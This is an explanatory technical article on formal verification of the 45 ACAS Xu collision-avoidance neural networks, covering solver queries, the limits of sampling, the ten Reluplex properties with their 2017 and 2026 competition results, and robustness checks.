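# Formal verification of collision-avoidance neural networks: what can be proved about their advisories, and why the method does not scale to large image classifiers

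## What is a collision-avoidance network, and what does it mean to verify one?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually carried out by software, to establish that a system meets a stated condition in every case the condition covers. A neural network computes outputs from inputs through layers of simple arithmetic, and verifying one means proving something about its output for every input in some range. Much of the early work concerned 45 small networks that recommend whether and how an unmanned aircraft should turn when another aircraft comes near. In their review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) call that work a catalyst for the whole field of neural network verification.

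The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the other is the intruder. The system gives the ownship one of five recommended manoeuvres, called advisories. Clear of conflict (COC) means that the ownship needs no turn. Weak left and weak right are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns at 3 degrees per second.

### From rules to a table

Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require large aircraft to carry an independent collision-avoidance system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which has been in broad use since the mid-1990s. TCAS follows if-then rules. It extends each aircraft's path in a straight line to calculate how soon and how closely the two will pass. If these figures fall below set thresholds, it compares a standard climb with a standard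 descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the mildest advisory that leaves enough vertical separation. Katz and colleagues report estimates from modelling studies that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and both pilots comply.

As traffic grew denser, TCAS began to produce many nuisance alerts. Its rules were hard to change because a small adjustment to one parameter could shift both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that engineers struggled to predict. Its fixed assumptions could also fail. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed air traffic control against its TCAS advisory, and the review lists the rigidity of the TCAS logic among the factors. In the early 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration began supporting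 a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X.

The ACAS X family includes ACAS Xa, the replacement for TCAS on large manned aircraft, which recommends climbs and descents. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, which often cannot climb or descend as quickly, so it also recommends turns. The networks cover only the turn advisories.

The designers of ACAS X wrote down a model of an encounter and had a computer work out the best advisory in each situation, instead of writing rules. The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (snapshots of the encounter), actions (the advisories), a transition model and a reward function. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the chosen action, and allows for an intruder that accelerates at random and a pilot who reacts late. The reward function puts a large penalty on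 a collision and smaller ones on issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Without the smaller penalties, the best policy would be to alert at almost everything.

A method known as dynamic programming then computes a score Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: the total reward to expect from taking a now and choosing well afterwards. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the update that the computer repeats:

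Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes the scores converge. The sum runs over all next states and the maximum over all next actions. All scores start at zero, and information about collisions spreads backwards from the states where a collision happens to the states that can lead to them.

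The result is a large table of scores. In flight, the system finds the current state in the table, looks up the score of each advisory and picks the best. Sensors are imperfect, so ACAS X takes a weighted average of the scores over several states the aircraft might be in. Engineers still influenced the scores by adjusting the penalties, and tuning ACAS X took 15 months.

### Why researchers compressed the table

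Dynamic programming of this kind needs a finite list of states, so the designers divided the range of each variable into steps. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu has seven variables. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated the full table at hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states in areas where the scores vary smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which still take more than 2 GB.

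The 2 GB table is too large for certified avionics. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted a version that would run on legacy equipment. They judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. Decision trees, which split the table into blocks and store one average per block, were too inaccurate at that size. With trees of up to 100 MB, the advisory still differed from the table's in over 6% of states.

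*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed storing a neural network on the aircraft instead of the table of scores. The network takes the seven variables and returns approximately the five scores in the table. It has about 600,000 parameters, and storing only these reduces the storage needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

A network that approximates the table can get every score almost right and still put the wrong advisory first, because in many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores. A network trained with ordinary squared error matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. When the researchers increased the training penalty for errors that could change the ranking, agreement rose to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, this network did better than the original table on most measures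 of safety and efficiency, which the researchers attribute to its smoothing out the table's jagged edges. Even so, the 2016 paper acknowledges "significant certification concerns".

Speed was a further problem, since one network of 600,000 parameters took longer to evaluate than the table took to read. The remedy was to train many small networks, each covering a part of the table, and to run only the one that applies. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe the outcome as an array of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. (This is Guy Katz; Sydney Katz is the first author of the 2025 review.)

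### The 45 networks

Five of the seven variables are inputs to a network, and the other two determine which network runs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the ranges below for the system's operation.

| Variable | Meaning | Range or values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet | network input |
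| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians | network input |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians | network input |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second | network input |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second | network input |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds | selects the network |
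| a_prev | previous advisory | the five advisories | selects the network |

The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. If the last advisory was weak left and τ is five seconds, the system runs the network for that pair. When the aircraft are at equal altitude, τ is 0, so the system uses only the five networks for that value. The τ values here are from the Reluplex paper. Bak and Tran list 50 seconds instead of 40, but the two descriptions otherwise agree.

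All 45 networks have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons each (300 in total), and five outputs. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In matrix form, if a layer has values V, the next hidden layer has values ReLU(W·V + B), where the weights W and constants B are fixed by training. The outputs are computed from the sixth hidden layer in the same way, but without the ReLU. Each network has 13,305 parameters, counting weights and constants, so the whole array has just under 600,000, which take up about 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

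The five outputs are the scores of the five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The 2018 compression paper and the formula for Q above use the opposite convention, in which the highest score is best, so anyone comparing the papers has to check the sign.

These networks are a research prototype. Katz and colleagues call them an early prototype in the Reluplex paper, and Julian and Kochenderfer add that the networks' training data came from an early version of the ACAS Xu table. According to the 2025 review, ACAS Xu itself looks up its turn advisory in one table and, in another, the message that coordinates the turn with the intruder's own system. Katz and colleagues mention networks there only as a way to compress the table, explored in recent work, and they expect that certifying systems with networks will require new regulatory processes. They do not state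 that no network version has entered service. But Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote the review and both compression papers, and he would be unlikely to leave out a fielded network, so very probably there is none. ACAS Xu did fly on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014, two years before the first paper on compressing its table with a network. Proofs about the 45 networks therefore do not apply to equipment now in the air.

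### What a proof has to show

An input region is a box in five dimensions, defined by a lower and an upper limit on each of the five inputs. A property is a statement that every input in a given region produces an output meeting a given condition. One property in the Reluplex paper is that the network never outputs clear of conflict (COC) when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and closing fast. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output breaks the property. For this property, it would be a particular distance, two angles and two speeds, all within the limits, for which COC has the lowest score.

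Nobody can check such a property by running the network on every input in the box. Verification instead uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, to look for a counterexample. SAT, for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the property fails. UNSAT, the answer the aircraft's designer hopes for, means that none exists, so the property holds for every input in the box.

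A network with a single neuron shows how this settles infinitely many cases at once. Let the output be y = 3 − ReLU(x), let the region be all x from 0 to 2, and let the property be that y never falls below 0.5. A counterexample would need ReLU(x) to be greater than 2.5. Since ReLU(x) is the larger of 0 and x, x would have to be greater than 2.5, which is outside the region. The answer is therefore UNSAT, and we can reach it without evaluating the network at any point. If the region runs from 0 to 3 instead, the same reasoning gives a counterexample such as x = 2.75, where y is 0.25, so the answer is SAT.

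A query about one of the 45 networks has the same form, but with five inputs and 300 neurons. The weighted sums, the comparison of scores and the limits on the inputs are all linear, and solvers have handled linear constraints efficiently for decades. The ReLUs make the query difficult because each one allows two cases. Katz and colleagues built their solver, Reluplex, to deal with ReLUs.

A SAT answer is easier to check than an UNSAT answer because it comes with five input values that anyone can run through the network to see which advisory comes out. An UNSAT answer comes with nothing comparable, so confidence in it depends on the solver. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Neither quality is much use alone. For example, a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Katz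 and colleagues prove on paper that the Reluplex procedure is both sound and complete, assuming exact arithmetic.

The researchers drew a head-on encounter from above, for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 0, and coloured each pixel according to the advisory the network would give if the intruder were at that spot. The pixels form coloured regions, and the advisory should be the same throughout each region. But the researchers had computed the map from a finite set of inputs, so they wanted to use verification to determine whether the advisory is the same at every point in a region, including the points nobody had evaluated.

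## Why can a plot or a simulation not show that the advisories are consistent?

The head-on map that Katz and colleagues drew from a finite set of inputs leaves out most of the input space. Its two axes are the coordinates of the intruder's position, which determine its distance and direction. The other three inputs, the intruder's heading and the speeds of the two aircraft, are fixed across the map, so a slightly faster intruder would need a new one.

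Suppose someone instead tried 100 values of each of the five inputs, which would take 100⁵, or ten billion, evaluations of one network. Each evaluation takes about 13,000 multiplications and as many additions, so a processor that does ten trillion operations a second would finish in under half a minute. But the grid would still be coarse. Spread over the operating range of 0 to 60,760 feet, 100 distances lie 614 feet apart. One property described above concerns intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and the grid would miss all of them because it has no distances between 1,227 and 1,841 feet. Ten times as many values of each input would take 100,000 times as many evaluations, about a month's work for the same processor, and would still leave gaps of 61 feet.

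The training data have gaps too. If the early table had about as many entries as the compressed one, 120 million, then each of the 45 networks had about 2.7 million to learn from, or roughly 19 values per input. A low training error is evidence only about those entries, and the network interpolates everywhere else.

### How three neurons can hide a wrong advisory

Gaps would be harmless if the scores could not change much between neighbouring points. But a few ReLUs are enough to build a narrow spike anywhere. Take a single input x and the function

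b(x) = [ReLU(x − a + w) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − w)] / w

Below a − w all three ReLUs are zero, so b is zero. At a − w the first ReLU switches on, and b rises with slope 1/w until it reaches 1 at x = a. There the second ReLU switches on with twice the weight and the opposite sign, so b falls at the same rate. It reaches zero at a + w, where the third ReLU switches on and cancels the slope. The result is a triangular bump of height 1 that is exactly zero at every point more than w from its centre.

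With a = 0.505 and w = 0.004, the bump runs from 0.501 to 0.509. A plot that samples x at every multiple of 0.01, including 0.50 and 0.51, gets zero each time.

If the network scores weak left at 0.2 and COC at 0.5 across a whole region, the advisory there is weak left, because the lowest score determines the advisory. Subtracting 0.6·b(x) from the COC score lowers it to −0.1 at x = 0.505 and makes COC the advisory from 0.503 to 0.507. If x were the distance to the intruder, scaled so that 1 stands for 60,760 feet, this stretch would be 243 feet long, but the plot would still show weak left everywhere.

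Because this bump depends on only one input, it forms a thin slab across the full range of the other four, and about one random sample in 250 would produce the wrong advisory. A few more neurons can make the affected region much smaller. They form one bump for each of the five inputs, add the bumps together, subtract 4 and apply another ReLU. The result is above zero only where all five bumps are close to their peaks. This takes 16 of the network's 300 neurons. With w = 0.004 and every input scaled to run from 0 to 1, the spike occupies less than three parts in ten trillion of the input space.

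This example was constructed by hand, and a network fitted to smooth scores may well contain nothing like it, but a clean plot would look the same whether or not it did.

### What samples do establish

Sampling can show that a property fails, since a single counterexample is enough. Searching for one is called falsification, and the network's scores can guide the search. The margin of COC is its score minus the lowest of the other four scores. COC is the advisory wherever the margin is negative, so the search can use projected gradient descent from several starting points, following the slope of the margin downhill while staying within the input region.

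Searching for counterexamples works well on the collision-avoidance networks. These networks are one of the benchmarks at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held yearly since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 186 ACAS Xu instances, each consisting of one property to check on one network. Of these, 47 have counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches by projected gradient descent, found counterexamples for 38. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found them for all 47, mostly in about a third of a second each. Some verifiers run such a search first and attempt a proof only if it finds no counterexample.

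But a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, because nobody can tell whether a claim of "holds" is true when no available tool can find a counterexample. The 2026 competition used 60 of its instances. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, found 39, PyRAT, third overall, found 7, and SuperSimple found none. These networks are extreme cases because their makers hid the counterexamples on purpose, but anyone who had relied on SuperSimple's search alone would have missed the faults in at least 45 instances.

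Random samples support a weaker, statistical claim. Suppose the network fails with probability p on an input drawn from some chosen distribution. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is at least 3/n, that chance is at most e^(−3), or just under 5%. So after n draws without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under that distribution is below about 3/n.

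Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification of collision-avoidance systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the encounters were independent and none had failed, the bound would put the failure rate below two per million encounters. That figure applies to encounters drawn from the simulator's distribution, and traffic near a particular airport may follow a different one. A faulty network also gives the same wrong advisory whenever it receives the same input, so a flight pattern that passes through a faulty region will trigger the fault every time.

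A network with a low failure rate can still give inconsistent advisories. If 1.5 million inputs were drawn uniformly at random, the chance that any of them would hit the 16-neuron spike would be about one in 2.4 million. This calculation supports the judgement of Katz and colleagues that simulation on this scale was insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in continuous networks.

### How a slope limit turns a grid into a proof

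A finite grid can prove a property if we also know how fast the scores can change. In the earlier example with a single input x and a grid of hundredths, the margin of COC is 0.3 at every grid point, and no value of x is more than 0.005 from a grid point. If the margin cannot change by more than L per unit of x, it is at least 0.3 − 0.005·L everywhere. For L = 50 this lower bound is 0.05, which is positive, so about a hundred evaluations, together with this bound on the rate of change, prove that COC is not the advisory at any x.

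With the bump in place, the steepest slope is 0.6/0.004 = 150. The guaranteed margin is then 0.3 − 0.75, which is negative, so the argument correctly gives no proof. Detecting this bump would take grid points less than 0.004 apart, and any grid that fine must have a point inside the faulty stretch.

The difficulty is finding L. The simplest method takes the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch the distance between two inputs, and multiplies these factors together. Each factor is easy to compute, and the ReLUs add none because they never stretch a distance. The ACAS Xu networks have seven layers of weights, so if each had a factor of 5, the product would be 5⁷, or 78,125. The true slope is usually far lower, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most, and a ReLU whose output is zero passes on no change.

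With five inputs, the required number of grid points grows with the fifth power of the limit L, so a loose limit makes the grid impractically large. For a margin of 0.3, a limit of 50 requires about 2 × 10¹¹ points, while a limit of 78,125 requires about 2 × 10²⁷.

Even with an exact slope, the method can prove consistency only at some distance from the borders between advisories. Where the network properly switches from weak left to COC, the two scores are equal, so the margin is zero and no grid is fine enough. Verifiers reduce the computation by calculating limits for each small box of inputs separately, because the scores vary less within a box than over the whole space.

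### A tool that infers "holds" from samples

SobolBox, a VNN-COMP 2026 entrant by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, answered "holds" based on samples, with no limit on the network's slope. It treats the network as a black box. It first spreads test points evenly over the input region with a Sobol sequence, which leaves fewer clumps and holes than random points do. It then starts from the points with the most extreme outputs and uses optimisation to push those outputs further. It reports a counterexample if it finds one. If the most extreme outputs it can find all satisfy the property, it may report that the property holds. Das's earlier tool, BoxRL-NNV, worked similarly but used a different sampling method, and Das (2025) tried it on part of the ACAS Xu benchmark.

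The lowest score that a search finds may be above the true lowest score, but never below it. A range built from samples therefore lies inside the true range, whereas a proof needs a range that contains the true one. In the bump example, the grid of hundredths would give a COC score of 0.5 throughout, so the tool's rule would give the answer "holds". Das calls the tool's "holds" answers "high-confidence but unsound" in its description, which Ladner and colleagues reprint.

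On ACAS Xu, SobolBox used sampling to report "holds" on 115 instances and find counterexamples in 42, with no penalties for wrong answers. It left 29 instances unanswered, and the property holds in 24 of those and fails in 5. This is evidence that narrow spikes are at least uncommon in these networks over the tested regions. However, we know the 115 "holds" answers were right because other tools proved them.

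Nor was sampling the cheaper option. SobolBox took about 66 seconds for each "holds" answer, while α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds or less for most of its proofs. Part of the difference is hardware, as α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a graphics processor. But the verifier nnenum ran on the same processor-only machine type as SobolBox and proved all 139 properties that hold, most of them in under ten seconds. (It also drew one penalty, on an instance where the property fails.)

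SobolBox did receive two penalties on another benchmark, cGAN, whose networks generate road images and, like ACAS Xu, have five effective inputs. Rival tools found counterexamples in 12 of its 21 instances. SobolBox found counterexamples in 10 of those 12 and was penalized on the other 2; it was correct on the remaining 9 instances. Ladner and colleagues do not give the cause of the penalties. SobolBox may have answered "holds" incorrectly both times, which is how one would expect the method to fail. But missing counterexamples are counted together with incorrect results, so it may instead have reported the violations without a valid input to demonstrate them.

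Black-box search was much less effective with more inputs. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, SobolBox found 203 of 662 violations and returned no "holds" answers, while SuperSimple found all 662 violations. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, SobolBox found more, 42 to 38. Following the slope seems to matter more as the number of inputs grows, though the comparison is rough because the two tools had different settings.

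### Proving limits on the probability of a violation

Between a statistical estimate and a proof that no violation exists, there is a third option: to prove limits on how probable a violation is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do this for nine of the ACAS Xu networks. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and cut the input space into boxes. A formula gives the probability that an input falls in a given box. The method then proceeds as follows:

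1. Pick the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Sample points in it and keep mainly those whose outputs lie close to the border between safe and unsafe.
3. Use these points to divide the box into smaller ones, with the cuts near that border.
4. Run CROWN, a tool that computes guaranteed limits on the outputs over a whole box, to label each new box as entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided.

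The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The method uses samples only to choose where to cut the boxes, so unlucky samples can widen the gap between the bounds but cannot make either bound false.

The test was property 2 from the Reluplex paper, which requires that COC never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Li and colleagues describe it as requiring that COC never be the best advisory. Their figures fit the original wording better, because COC ought to be the best advisory for most distant, slow intruders, and their version would therefore fail almost everywhere.

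| Network | Lower limit | Upper limit | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 47 s |
| 3-1 | 92.3% | 97.2% | 4.9% | 190 s |
| 3-7 | 92.4% | 100.0% | 7.6% | 386 s |

These three of the nine networks include the narrowest and the widest ranges. The upper limit for 3-7 is slightly below 100% before rounding. For network 3-1, the limits prove that at least 2.8% of the probability lies on inputs that violate the property. For network 1-6, they do not show whether any violations exist, but they prove that the probability of one is at most 1.5%. If a million random samples contained no violations, the upper limit would be 0.0003% at 95% confidence. That is thousands of times lower than the proved limit, but it could be wrong by chance, while the proved limit could not. Both limits hold only for the assumed distribution of inputs.

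More inputs weaken this method too. Li and colleagues also tested networks that land a simulated rocket, which have nine inputs and only 100 hidden neurons. The undecided share ranged from 8% to 65%, partly because they let the method ignore larger leftover boxes than they had for ACAS Xu. They acknowledge that the approach still suffers from the "curse of dimensionality" in the worst case. A simpler method that always halves a box along its longest side did not finish within two hours on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks.

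### Where sampling does better than proof

The 3/n bound does not depend on the number of inputs or neurons. Three million samples without a failure put the failure rate below one in a million, at 95% confidence, whether the network has 300 neurons or 300 million, provided it is practical to run the network three million times. This is why some verifiers now include a sampling mode. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, has one based on conformal prediction, which uses test samples to set a range that will contain a new output with a stated probability. Its developers report that this mode works better than their exact methods on large networks with many inputs, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. Randomised smoothing, which certifies large image classifiers, relies on samples for the same reason.

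Simulation can also test more than the network. A simulated encounter can include sensor errors, a slow pilot, an intruder that turns unexpectedly and a long series of advisories, each of which changes the network's next input. All of these affect whether two aircraft collide, but a property about one network's output over one box of inputs includes none of them. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round of a separate yearly comparison of tools that search whole systems for failures.

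A simulation can also show how much a wrong advisory matters. A verifier treats the 243-foot stretch in the example above like any other violation. But two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second would cross it in about an eighth of a second, and a simulated encounter would show whether so brief a lapse changes how closely they pass.

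## Which properties of the advisories have been stated and proved?

A solver can prove or disprove only the properties it is given, and Katz and colleagues wrote ten for the 45 networks. These properties are meant to check that the networks recommend no unnecessary turns, give the same advisory throughout any region where one advisory is right, and recommend no strong turns while τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, is still long.

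Two numbers identify each network. The first is the position of the previous advisory in the list COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The second is the position of τ among its nine values. Network 2-9, for example, runs after a weak left advisory when τ is 100 seconds.

The table gives the ten properties, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Angles increase counter-clockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. Any input not listed in a row may take any value in the operating range.

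| Property | Input region | Required output | Networks tested in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score at most 1,500 | all 45 |
| 2 | same as property 1 | COC does not have the worst score | the 36 with a turn as previous advisory |
| 3 | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC is not the advisory | all except 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9 |
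| 4 | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; v_int 700 to 800 | COC is not the advisory | all except 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9 |
| 5 | ρ 250 to 400; θ 0.2 to 0.4; ψ −π to −π + 0.005; v_own 100 to 400; v_int 0 to 400 | strong right | 1-1 |
| 6 | ρ 12,000 to 62,000; θ ≥ 0.7 or θ ≤ −0.7; ψ −π to −π + 0.005 | COC | 1-1 |
| 7 | the whole operating range | neither strong turn | 1-9 |
| 8 | θ −π to −0.75π; ψ −0.1 to 0.1; v_own and v_int 600 to 1,200 | COC or weak left | 2-9 |
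| 9 | ρ 2,000 to 7,000; θ −0.4 to −0.14; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 100 to 150; v_int 0 to 150 | strong left | 3-3 |
| 10 | ρ 36,000 to 60,760; θ 0.7 to π; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 900 to 1,200; v_int 600 to 1,200 | COC | 4-5 |

Properties 1 and 2 apply when the intruder is more than ten miles away and much slower than the ownship. Property 1 sets an upper limit on the COC score, and property 2 requires that COC not have the highest score. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, so neither property requires it to select COC.

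Properties 3 and 4 forbid COC when the intruder is directly ahead. Property 3 covers an intruder coming head-on, and property 4 covers one flying in the same direction as the ownship but 200 to 500 feet per second slower.

Properties 5 to 10 each state what one network may recommend in one region. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close on the left. Property 9 requires the network to switch from a weak right advisory to strong left when an intruder is near on the right.

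### "Strong right everywhere in this box" as a query

Property 5 shows how a statement about consistency becomes a question for a solver. Write y_COC, y_WL, y_WR, y_SL and y_SR for the scores of the five advisories. The solver looks for five input values that satisfy all of these limits:

- 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400
- 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4
- −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005
- 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400
- 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400

and for which at least one of the other scores is as low as that of strong right, or lower:

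y_COC ≤ y_SR, or y_WL ≤ y_SR, or y_WR ≤ y_SR, or y_SL ≤ y_SR

Because the conditions are joined by "or", the solver can split the question into four, one for each rival advisory. If all four are UNSAT, no rival can match strong right anywhere in the box, and the property holds. If any is SAT, the property fails. Counting a tie as a violation is cautious, because a tie doesn't determine which advisory the system would issue.

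A property of the form "never COC", such as property 3, is violated by any input where COC beats or ties with all four turns at once, so checking it takes one query with four comparisons joined by "and". Property 8 permits two advisories, COC and weak left. It is violated by any input where weak right, strong left or strong right scores better than both, so checking it takes three queries, one for each of those turns, with two comparisons each.

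The box must exclude places where the advisory should change. Suppose strong right is the correct advice up to 420 feet and weak right is correct beyond that. If the box ran to 450 feet, the solver would return SAT with an intruder at, say, 430 feet, where the network correctly advises weak right. The network's border may also be a few feet from the correct one, which is harmless but would still produce a counterexample. So whoever draws the box has to know roughly where the borders are and leave some room.

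The proofs do not cover the strips left out. Errors are likely to be concentrated there, because the two best scores are almost equal near a border.

### The verdicts of 2017 and 2026

In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked 171 pairs of a property and a network. They proved the property for 130 pairs, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on 5. VNN-COMP 2026 tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The property holds in 139 of these 186 instances and fails in 47.

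| Property | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds on 41, no answer on 4 | holds on 45 |
| 2 | holds on 1, fails on 35 | holds on 6, fails on 39 |
| 3 | holds on 42 | holds on 42, fails on 3 |
| 4 | holds on 42 | holds on 42, fails on 3 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | hold | hold |
| 7 | no answer | fails |
| 8 | fails | fails |

Ladner and colleagues identify the 186 instances only by number. The breakdown for 2026 assumes that they are numbered by property and then by network, both in order. The totals fit this ordering. It also places the failures of properties 3 and 4 on networks 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9, the same three that the 2017 tests left out, which supports the assumption.

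Those six failures are no cause for alarm. The three networks run when the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so COC is a sensible advisory because they pass each other within a second, one well above the other.

Property 2 is harder to dismiss. If COC has the worst score, the network recommends a turn because of a slow aircraft ten miles away, which is the kind of unnecessary advisory that the first of the three aims rules out. Katz and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the networks' design, nevertheless report the behaviour as acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. After a turn advisory, a network may therefore keep recommending a turn even when the intruder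 is far away.

This explains why the previous turn might beat COC, but not why all four turns do, including those in the opposite direction. Property 2 fails only when all four beat COC. In the 2026 results, if the numbering is as assumed, property 2 also fails on networks 1-2 to 1-6, where the previous advisory was COC. A bias towards repetition should favour COC on those networks. The five scores for a distant intruder may be so close together that small approximation errors decide their order. That would make the violations mild, but it is a different defence from the one given in 2017.

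The faulty inputs seem to take up only a small part of the region, at least on network 3-1, where Li and colleagues proved that the probability of a violation is below 8%.

The 2017 and 2026 results also conflict slightly. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested in 2017, but in the 2026 results it fails on 34 of them and holds on 3-3 and 4-2. The later results therefore contradict at least one counterexample from 2017. They are probably right, since five tools proved the property on 3-3 and six proved it on 4-2. Rounding errors or slight differences in how the two tests encoded the networks could explain the difference.

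Property 8 fails on network 2-9, which runs after a weak left advisory, with 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost. The property covers cases where the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, flying almost parallel to it. It requires the network to either continue the weak left turn or declare the aircraft clear of conflict. The solver found an input where the network did neither, and where its advisory differed from the lookup table's. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The competition still uses the original networks, so the property still fails there.

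Property 7 was the most ambitious of the ten, because its region is the entire operating range of network 1-9. It is also the only one that directly tests the third aim, no strong turns while τ is long. The 2017 solver gave no answer. In 2026, six of the thirteen tools found a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so in under half a second. So in at least one encounter, this network would go straight from COC to a strong turn with 100 seconds left before loss of vertical separation. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the encounter, and a yes-or-no verdict cannot show whether such inputs are common or confined to a small part of the input space.

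### Robustness around a single point

Stating a local robustness property takes less knowledge of the system than drawing a box by hand. The network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if it gives the same advisory at every input x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. Checking this is again a query about a box, centred on x with sides of length 2δ, and the required output is the advisory the network gives at x.

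Katz and colleagues tested whether one network's advisory stayed the same for all inputs within δ of a given point, using five arbitrary points and values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. Around three of the points, the advisory was constant at 0.1. Around the other two, it was constant at 0.025 but not at 0.05. The solver can find the largest safe δ to any precision by binary search.

Katz and colleagues do not give the units of δ. If each input is scaled to a range of width 1, as is common for such networks, then a δ of 0.1 allows the distance to vary by about 6,000 feet either way, each angle by 36 degrees and each speed by 110 or 120 feet per second, all at the same time. The right advisory may well change within a region that large. A counterexample at 0.05 could therefore be an error or a correct change of advisory, and the acceptable δ has to be chosen separately for each point, as they point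 out.

Another weakness of local robustness is that it does not test whether the advisory at x is correct. If the network is wrong at x, a proof shows only that it gives the same wrong advisory throughout the region around x that the proof covers.

### Finding regions from the data

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from the same year, derives the regions from the training data. It assumes that where many neighbouring data points have the same correct label, the network should give that label throughout the region. For the collision-avoidance networks, the labels are the advisories.

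Their method adapts k-means, a standard way of dividing points into k groups, or clusters. K-means starts with k arbitrary centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It ignores the labels, so a cluster can contain several of them. Gopinath and colleagues changed this as follows:

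1. Set k to the number of different labels in the data and run k-means.
2. Keep every cluster whose points all have the same label.
3. Run k-means again inside each mixed cluster, with k set to the number of labels found there.
4. Repeat until no mixed clusters are left.

In the toy example, two kinds of point are mixed together on a plane. Plain k-means with k = 2 puts both kinds in one cluster. The modified version keeps splitting until it has five clusters, three of one kind and two of the other. The centre and radius of each final cluster define the region given to the verifier, Reluplex. The radius is the distance from the centre to the cluster's farthest point.

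The verifier then checks one wrong label at a time, which Gopinath and colleagues call targeted robustness. In their example, a network that reads traffic lights must not mistake green for red or red for green, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable. For an aircraft, the verifier might prove that the network never advises COC in a region, even if it can advise either weak left or strong left there. Property 3 is also targeted, since it rules out COC but allows any of the four turns. A region is fully safe if it passes the check for every wrong label.

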